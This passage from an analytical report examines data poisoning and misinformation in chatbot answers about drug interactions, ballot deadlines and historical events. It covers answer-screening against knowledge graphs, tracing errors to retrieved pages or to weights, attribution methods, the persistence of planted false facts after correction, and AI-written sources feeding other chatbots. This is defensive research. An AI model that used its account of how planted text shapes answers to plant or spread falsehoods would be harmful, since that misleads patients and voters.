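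These experiments suggest testing a model on the tasks in which people use a fact. For the toddler's medicine, an auditor could ask for the dose, a medication schedule and a note to a babysitter. For the ballot, the auditor could ask what the deadline is and whether a ballot that arrives on Wednesday will count.

### Screening answers against medical facts

If a program can check every answer, a developer doesn't need to know which facts are corrupted. Alber and colleagues built such a program for medicine around a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. An entry might link "ibuprofen" and "anticoagulant" by the relation "raises the risk of bleeding with". The program matches the claims in an answer against the graph and marks those it can't verify as potential misinformation (Hackaday, *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning*,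 2025). Because it checks only the answer, it needs no access to the model's weights or training data, and it can also catch invented claims.

In a test on 1,000 passages, the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Researchers call this share recall. They also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

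Solving for precision gives:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 80%

About eight in ten flags in the test were therefore correct. A hospital could not expect the same precision, because it depends on how common harmful passages are. The study's summary doesn't say how common they were in the test, so estimating the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless passages flagged) requires an assumption. If a quarter of the test passages were harmful, 1,000 passages would contain 250 harmful ones, of which the program would have caught about 230. At 80% precision, it would also have flagged about 56 of the 750 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 7.5%.

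Now suppose that a chatbot gives 10,000 medical answers and only 1% are harmful:

100 harmful answers × 91.9% ≈ 92 correct flags

9,900 harmless answers × 7.5% ≈ 740 false alarms

92 ÷ (92 + 740) ≈ 11%

Nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms, although the program works exactly as well as before. The result varies a good deal with the assumption about the test:

| Harmful share assumed in the test | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 answers | Share of flags that are correct |
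|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.6% | about 2,230 | 4% |
| 25% | 7.5% | about 740 | 11% |
| 10% | 2.5% | about 250 | 27% |

The flags are more useful for deciding which answers deserve a second check than for blocking answers or warning users. Blocking every flagged answer would withhold a lot of good advice, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on so many correct answers. In the middle row, a reviewer would read about 830 answers instead of 10,000 and still see 92 of the 100 harmful ones. In a live chat, where there is no time for a reviewer, the flag could make the chatbot look up the official product information before it replies.

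The program would probably miss some kinds of error more often than others, and this would affect which harmful answers are among the eight it misses. A graph that records which medicine treats which condition can't be used to catch a wrong dose for a toddler unless it also stores doses by age or weight. The program also can't detect missing advice unless somebody specifies what a complete answer contains. New medicines cause false alarms. The program would rightly flag the claim that the new anticoagulant is safe to combine with ibuprofen, but it would also flag true statements about the drug until somebody added it to the graph.

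### What to check voting rules and history against

For voting rules, the natural reference is a table compiled from official sources, with a separate entry for each place, election and way of voting. Each entry needs start and end dates, since a rule such as Arizona's temporary deadline for confirming signatures applies only to some elections. A program could then compare the deadline in an answer with the one in the table, which is simpler than interpreting a medical claim. The hard part is keeping the table up to date when a court changes a rule shortly before an election. The program also needs the voter's location, including the county if the rule varies within a state.

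Flags on voting answers would be more likely to be correct than flags on medical answers, as long as wrong voting answers remain common. In the ten-state test of June 2026, 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate. If a program for voting rules had the same recall and 7.5% false-alarm rate as the medical one, it would flag 110 of the 120 wrong answers in every 1,000, along with 66 of the 880 others, so about 62% of its flags would be correct. Those rates come from medicine and may not hold for voting. Missing steps need a separate check, because an answer that leaves out a required identification number contains no false statement for the program to find.

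A chatbot with access to such a table could also answer from it directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic intend with the data from Democracy Works. Screening would still catch answers that differ from the table, for instance because the chatbot followed an old web page instead.

Some parts of a historical account, such as dates, places, court verdicts and the contents of archived documents, can also go into a table. For the Kyshtym disaster, a list of core facts would include the explosion, the radiation and the evacuations, and a program could flag any answer that leaves one out. This would catch omissions, the most common fault in the test with 500 contested events. Where historians disagree, for example about a death toll, the entry would have to store the range of estimates and the evidence for each. The program could then flag an answer that presents one figure as settled.

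Wording is harder to check, since an account can be false even when every number in it is correct. Somebody also has to decide which facts belong on the list and whether "resettlement" is an acceptable word for a deportation. A government that falsifies its history could supply its own list, and a program that used it would flag the true answers. The medical graph has the same weakness in principle, but researchers around the world can retest a claim about a drug interaction, which they can't do with a claim about a massacre. For contested history, it is therefore safer to show readers the evidence and its sources than to rely on a program to label answers true or false.

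### Tracing a false answer to its source

Anyone who finds a false answer needs to know where it came from, because removing a web page won't help if the error is in the weights. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that hospitals can mistake an error from training for an attack on the running system. Retrieval is the easiest place to start, because the developer can see everything the model received. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says retrieval is also often the more pressing risk for chatbots that search, though it refers more to hidden commands in documents than to false pages.

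Suppose a chatbot tells the voter that ballots may arrive on the Friday after the election. The developer first checks the saved system prompt and the retrieved pages. If one page says Friday, the developer asks the same question again with and without the page, perhaps 20 times each because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. If the chatbot says Friday in 18 of the 20 answers with the page and in 1 of 20 without it, the page almost certainly caused the error. If it says Friday just as often without the page, the error comes from the weights, even if the original answer cited the page. A result in between suggests that both contribute.

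Telling a learned error from an invented one is harder. Consistency is only weak evidence that an error was learned, even though a learned claim should have the same details in every answer, while the day in an invented one might change from Thursday to Saturday. A model can also repeat a wrong number without having seen a false document about the subject. In the bushfire study, models trained on neutral text often gave 133 as the number of people charged, although they had never seen the misleading posts.

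The developer can also search the training text for the claim. A match shows that the model could have learned the claim there, but doesn't prove that it did. Finding no match doesn't rule out the training text as the source, because the claim may appear there in different words. Outsiders can't search a private corpus. They can check whether the model completes a suspicious article word for word, as DFRLab did with Llama, but a model can learn a claim without memorising the article.

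Data attribution is an attempt to measure the influence of each training document on an answer. In principle, the influence of a document on the answer "Friday" is:

log p("Friday") for the model trained on everything − log p("Friday") for a model trained without the document

This would mean retraining the model once for every document. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions take hundreds of training runs, which rules them out for large models. Other methods need less computation because they use the model without retraining it. One calculates the direction in which training on a document would push the weights, and the direction that would make the false answer more likely. The more closely the two directions agree, the higher the document scores.

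Jiao and colleagues tested how well such methods find the training examples behind a fact. They replaced names in the examples with wrong but related ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would not make the task too easy. The best method compared directions in this way and placed 62.6% of the relevant examples among its top 50. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, reached 62.5%, and a search for shared words reached 31.3%. These figures are for a model with 8 billion weights, which was too large for two of the more elaborate methods.

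Both leading methods usually put a relevant example at or very near the top of the list, so they are useful for starting an investigation. They are less suitable for removing every relevant example, since more than a third fell outside the top 50. When the researchers removed the examples the methods identified and retrained the model, its factual answers changed the most, which is good evidence that those examples had influenced it. However, no method was best at every task.

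The methods also confuse texts that are similar in style but opposite in meaning. In another test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and used each method to rank them all. When the harmless examples included polite refusals of similar requests, the attribution methods did much worse and flagged many of the refusals, while programs trained to recognise unsafe text did almost as well as before. An attribution method used to trace a false ballot deadline might likewise flag a fact-check that quotes the date to refute it, so a person still has to read the flagged texts.

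Copied errors are also harder to trace. If 50 sites have published the same false deadline, removing any one page from the training data changes the chatbot's answer very little, so each page appears to have almost no influence. The developer would have to measure the copies' influence as a group, which requires a good record of sources.

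## How severe each case would be and whether it can be undone

A developer who has traced a false answer to its source still has to decide how urgently to fix it. A rough estimate of the damage multiplies four numbers:

severity = people who ask × chance of a false answer × share who act on it unchecked × harm to each

Here is an example with invented numbers. Over a year, 100,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with a certain anticoagulant. The chatbot wrongly says yes to 2% of them, and a quarter of those 2,000 people take both medicines without checking:

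100,000 × 2% × 25% = 500 people

Corrupted data raises the chance of a false answer, but the other numbers in the formula affect the total harm just as much. Halving the share of people who act on an answer without checking it protects as many people as halving the error rate. The harm to each person is the hardest number to fill in because different kinds of harm have no common unit. The formula works for comparing two wrong doses, but not for working out how many uncounted votes are as bad as one serious bleed.

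### How many people ask and how many check

Far more people ask chatbots about health than about voting procedure. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 put the share at one in four, according to HealthDay (2026). In a May 2026 poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. The monthly figure is surprisingly close to the yearly ones, so the exact numbers probably depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

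Of the 8% of adults who used chatbots for election information before the midterms, most asked about candidates, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Only 40% asked how to register, where to vote or how to vote by mail, which is a small share of all adults:

8% × 40% = 3.2%

The National Conference on Citizenship's higher figure, the 40% who used AI for at least one election task, was up from 28% two weeks earlier, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. Pew's figure is the better basis for the ballot example because Pew asked about voting procedure separately. But that figure leaves out people who only read the AI summary above their search results.

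It is harder to find out how many people check an answer before acting on it. In KFF's first poll, 42% of those who had asked about physical health and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. These figures can't simply replace the invented 25%, because some people who didn't see a doctor may not have acted on the answer, or may have read the label, and some who did see one may already have taken the medicine. If all 42% had acted on the answer, the number of people in the example would rise from 500 to 840.

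People who are confident they can spot false health information may be less likely to check a chatbot's advice. In a KFF poll, 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly said they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. The poll didn't test whether people in either group could do this.

Some voters use chatbots for the races that are hardest to check. A Californian interviewed for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) said he might ask one about obscure elections for which he had no usual source. Several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) relied on chatbots for minor races, which get less news coverage. These few interviews can't show how common this is, but such voters would be relying on chatbots for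 subjects where a few false pages can dominate the available information.

David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, advised Marketplace's audience to ask several models the same question and compare the answers. This works well when the models' mistakes are independent. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%). But if both learned the same outdated rule from the same pages, they can both be wrong nearly 5% of the time, and the user will take their agreement as confirmation.

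### What each mistake costs

The table applies the formula to the three cases, leaving out the harm to each person.

| Invented example | Medicine | Ballot deadline | Little-known massacre |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 100,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a false answer | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| Share who act on it unchecked | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| People affected | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |

Only the 3,200 figure has any basis in data. It applies Pew's 3.2% to a county with 100,000 adults, and it is an overestimate because most of those people would have asked about something other than the postal deadline. The 50% comes from the earlier example, which had four false pages and four true ones about 2026. For the massacre, "acting" means accepting the false account or repeating it.

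The ballot error affects nearly as many people as the medical one, although only a thirtieth as many people ask about the ballot rule. The training data contains little accurate text about a local rule to counter false claims, so the chance of a false answer can be far higher.

If 2% of the 500 people in the medical case bleed seriously, ten people will need urgent treatment, and some may die or never fully recover. The other 490 will notice nothing, so they will have no reason to report the answer. A correction can still help people who take both medicines every day, since someone who learns of the mistake after a week can stop, but it comes too late for a toddler who has swallowed one large overdose.

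Many patients have a professional who could catch the error. In the same KFF poll, reported by PBS, about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year. In the Gallup survey, more than half used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. But 19% of KFF's chatbot users named the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason for asking a chatbot, and 18% had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the shares were 29% and 38%. People who turn to a chatbot because of cost or lack of access to a doctor may therefore be less likely than other users to have someone who could correct it.

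A late ballot costs each of the 400 voters one vote, and nobody can give it back once the election is over. The effect on the result depends on how those voters would have voted. If they split evenly between two candidates, the margin doesn't change. If 60% preferred one of them, that candidate loses:

400 × (60% − 40%) = 80 votes

Losing 400 votes in one county could decide a race for a county office. The same 400 lost votes spread across the country would hardly affect any result, though each voter would have lost just as much. The lost votes would also come disproportionately from younger people, because 11% of adults under 50 in Pew's survey used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

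The harm from a false account of a massacre builds up as the 1,000 people who accept it repeat it to pupils, readers or the victims' relatives, though they aren't themselves injured or made to miss a deadline. If 1% of them publish it, the web gains ten false pages. If there were only ten accurate pages about the event, half the pages would now be false, and the next model trained on them would be more likely to repeat the false account.

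A false historical account can be corrected decades later if the evidence survives. The Soviet government acknowledged the Kyshtym disaster 32 years after it happened, and historians could still use the admission. Voters misled about a ballot deadline have only days to learn of the error, and a patient given harmful advice may have only hours.

### When one system's text becomes another's source

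A false account can also spread without anyone repeating it on purpose, because chatbots now read text that other AI systems wrote. Fortune (2025) reports that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, went online in October 2025 and had 885,279 articles a day later, and that xAI produces them partly from Wikipedia material.

By January 2026 ChatGPT was citing the encyclopedia Grokipedia. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions, the chatbot cited Grokipedia nine times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. It did not cite Grokipedia on widely scrutinised subjects such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but did on more obscure ones, including Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of certain foundations. One answer alleged closer links between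 the Iranian state and the telecoms company MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia does.

Another answer repeated discredited claims about Sir Richard Evans, a historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Much less text exists about any one historian than about the Holocaust, so there is less accurate text to counter false claims about him. Readers who come to distrust Evans may also distrust the evidence he presented.

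Accounts of the test differ on whether users could see where the text came from. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that ChatGPT did not list Grokipedia as a source. This conflicts with the nine citations unless some answers named it and others didn't. The article also reports that Claude's answers contained material from Grokipedia.

The Guardian chose its questions, so its nine citations in about a dozen answers don't show how often Grokipedia is cited in ordinary use. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes The Verge on a much larger test by the search marketing firm Ahrefs. Across 13.6 million ChatGPT prompts, more than 263,000 answers (about 1.9%) referred to Grokipedia, while 2.9 million (about 21%) referred to the English Wikipedia. Grokipedia was a minor source overall, but ChatGPT often placed it among the first sources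 it cited. Google's AI Overviews more often listed it as one of several.

All of this happened through retrieval, so blocking the site or correcting an article could change the next answer. The error becomes harder to remove if somebody copies ChatGPT's answer onto a website and a crawler collects the page for another model's training set. A mistake could then pass from Wikipedia to Grokipedia, then to ChatGPT, a web page and a new model. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) warns that chatbots give people summaries without showing where the information came from. Someone who finds the same claim on Wikipedia, on Grokipedia and in a chatbot's answer may not realise that all three come from one source.

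The Guardian's test demonstrates one link in this chain, from Grokipedia to ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have followed a particular false claim through the whole chain. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because no concrete harm had come to light, though that assessment is AI-generated.

### Blocking a source or adding a better one

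When a chatbot retrieves a false claim from a web page, blocking that page leaves its copies on other sites, so giving the chatbot an official source can be a better fix. An audit at Princeton University tracked what happened to one such source, the Democracy Works data in ChatGPT, after the 2026 midterms.

*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study in which people in five states with close Senate races sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Before the vote, 160 people took part, and ChatGPT cited Democracy Works for 78% of the questions asking for voting advice. When 167 people asked again between 11 and 14 November, it cited Democracy Works for none of those questions. Between the two rounds, answers that recommended a candidate rose from 2 of 576 to 34 of 616.

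The later questions asked whom the person "should have voted for", so the researchers can't tell whether the change was caused by this wording or by the end of the election. They also didn't ask about procedure, so ChatGPT may have kept using the official data for deadlines. Some voters still need that data after Election Day, for example to confirm a signature on a postal ballot. A safeguard that a developer can switch on without retraining can also disappear without notice, and an outsider would find out only by repeating the test.

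### Correcting the weights

Later training on other text may not remove a false claim from a model's weights. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them for another 2,048 steps on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The false answers also remained in earlier tests with four families of models.

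Training on the true facts restored the direct answers but, as the card game showed, not the decisions built on them. To find out whether the correction itself was to blame, Tian and Rizoiu compared it with the same amount of training on text without the target countries. They did this for poisoned and clean models and calculated:

cost of correction = (poisoned, corrected − poisoned, other text) − (clean, corrected − clean, other text)

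Each term is the percentage of games in which the model led to the right card. A result of zero would mean that the correction affected both kinds of model equally. The three runs gave results of −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points, so the correction did far more damage to models that had first learned the false capitals.

On 696 of 825 boards, the corrected model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question and still led to a wrong card. The corrected models had regained the fact but lost much of their ability to answer whether a country's capital was among four named cities, even when the false belief made no difference. If Paris and Berlin are both named, the answer is "yes" whichever of them the model takes for France's capital, and if neither is named, the answer is "no". The corrected models got 39.1% of such questions right, compared with 86.1% for the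 corrected clean models.

The false capitals in this test formed a cycle, with each country assigned another's capital, so correcting them meant undoing a whole set of swaps. A single wrong ballot deadline would be simpler to correct. Web text also usually contains the truth alongside the falsehood, and when the poisoned text included both, correction lowered the share of right picks only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

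Corrected Llama and Gemma models lost decisions whether they started out clean or poisoned. A developer who corrects the toddler's dose therefore has to rerun the tests of schedules and notes as well as check the dose again.

### Starting again and warning users

Retraining without the false documents avoids this problem, but it is extremely expensive for one fact. If a correction needs 5 million tokens, as implanting a false fact sometimes did, and the original pretraining used 11 trillion, starting again means processing 2.2 million times as much text:

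11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 2,200,000

Going back to a version saved before the model saw the false text would cost less than retraining from scratch. If the text arrived in the last tenth of training, the developer would have to repeat only that tenth. This helps when the false text arrives in a late update, but developers usually mix their pretraining text, so a claim that appears on many pages will probably come up early in training. The developer also has to find and remove every copy of the claim before retraining, or the new model may learn it too.

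Waiting for the next model is cheaper, since the developer will train one anyway. That may be acceptable for a mistake about a medieval battle. For a mistake about a ballot deadline two weeks away, only an official table or a corrected line in the system prompt would fix the answer in time. For a dangerous dose, the developer could make the chatbot look up the product label until the new model is ready. A hospital that has downloaded the old weights won't get any of these fixes unless it replaces its copy.

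Fixing the model also does nothing for people who have already read the false answer. A company that stores conversations could search them for the error and warn the users. In the invented ballot case, 1,600 people (half of 3,200) received the wrong date, and the company can't know which 400 of them will act on it. Suppose it finds 60% of the 1,600 in its records and half of those read the warning in time:

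1,600 × 60% × 50% = 480 people warned

If the 400 are as easy to reach as everyone else, the warning saves 120 votes and 280 ballots still arrive late. The company would miss people who had deleted their conversations and, in many cases, those who had used another firm's product built on the same model. A public notice from the county could reach some of them. After a medical error, the company could also warn doctors and pharmacists, who may see patients the message misses. After a false historical account, people who read a worksheet or web page based on the chatbot's answer would be hard to reach.

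### Are ordinary errors the bigger problem?

Ordinary mistakes are much more common than any known effect of planted text, so some of the concern about poisoning may be misplaced. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the answers in the Brennan Center's tests contained at least one factual error. In the October test of voter questions, the errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. NPR reports that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors among seven products. If false pages were the main cause, one would expect most of the products to get the same questions wrong.

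Even ordinary errors may be less of a worry for voters than the highest published error rates suggest. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which most answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time.

The county example allows a rough comparison. If 5.9% of the county's 3,200 askers got a misleading answer, as in the October test, and a quarter of them acted on it, ordinary mistakes would affect:

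3,200 × 5.9% × 25% ≈ 47 people

The false deadline affected 400 people in one county, but ordinary mistakes happen everywhere. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, equivalent to 2,700 counties of this size, so ordinary mistakes would affect about 127,000 people nationally. Somebody would have to successfully plant a false deadline in more than 300 such counties to affect as many. The 25% is invented, and many of the errors would not stop anyone from voting, but different assumptions would have to shift the ratio several hundredfold before a false deadline in one county did more harm than ordinary mistakes across the rest of the country.

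In an election, though, the harm depends on how many people in one place make the same mistake, rather than on the total. The 400 all miss the same deadline in the same place, which could change who wins, while the 47 people in each county make different mistakes, and some of them notice in time or lose nothing. A person who plants a false deadline can also choose a close race and publish shortly before the vote, when few people have time to correct it. An outdated county page can cause the same concentrated harm by accident, so the number of people who share an error matters more than whether anyone intended it.

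Planted text is rare now but may become more common, because people are already trying to influence what chatbots say. Campaigns now write material for chatbots to pick up, and Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists data-poisoning attacks on chatbots among the factors that worsened the misuse of AI in the 2025 elections. Neither is evidence that these efforts have changed anyone's vote.

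Ordinary errors outnumber planted ones, so a company with a limited budget has good reason to start with current official data. That data would also protect voters from most false deadlines planted in training data. This argument is weaker for history, where a government can plant text for decades and no official table can settle a dispute.
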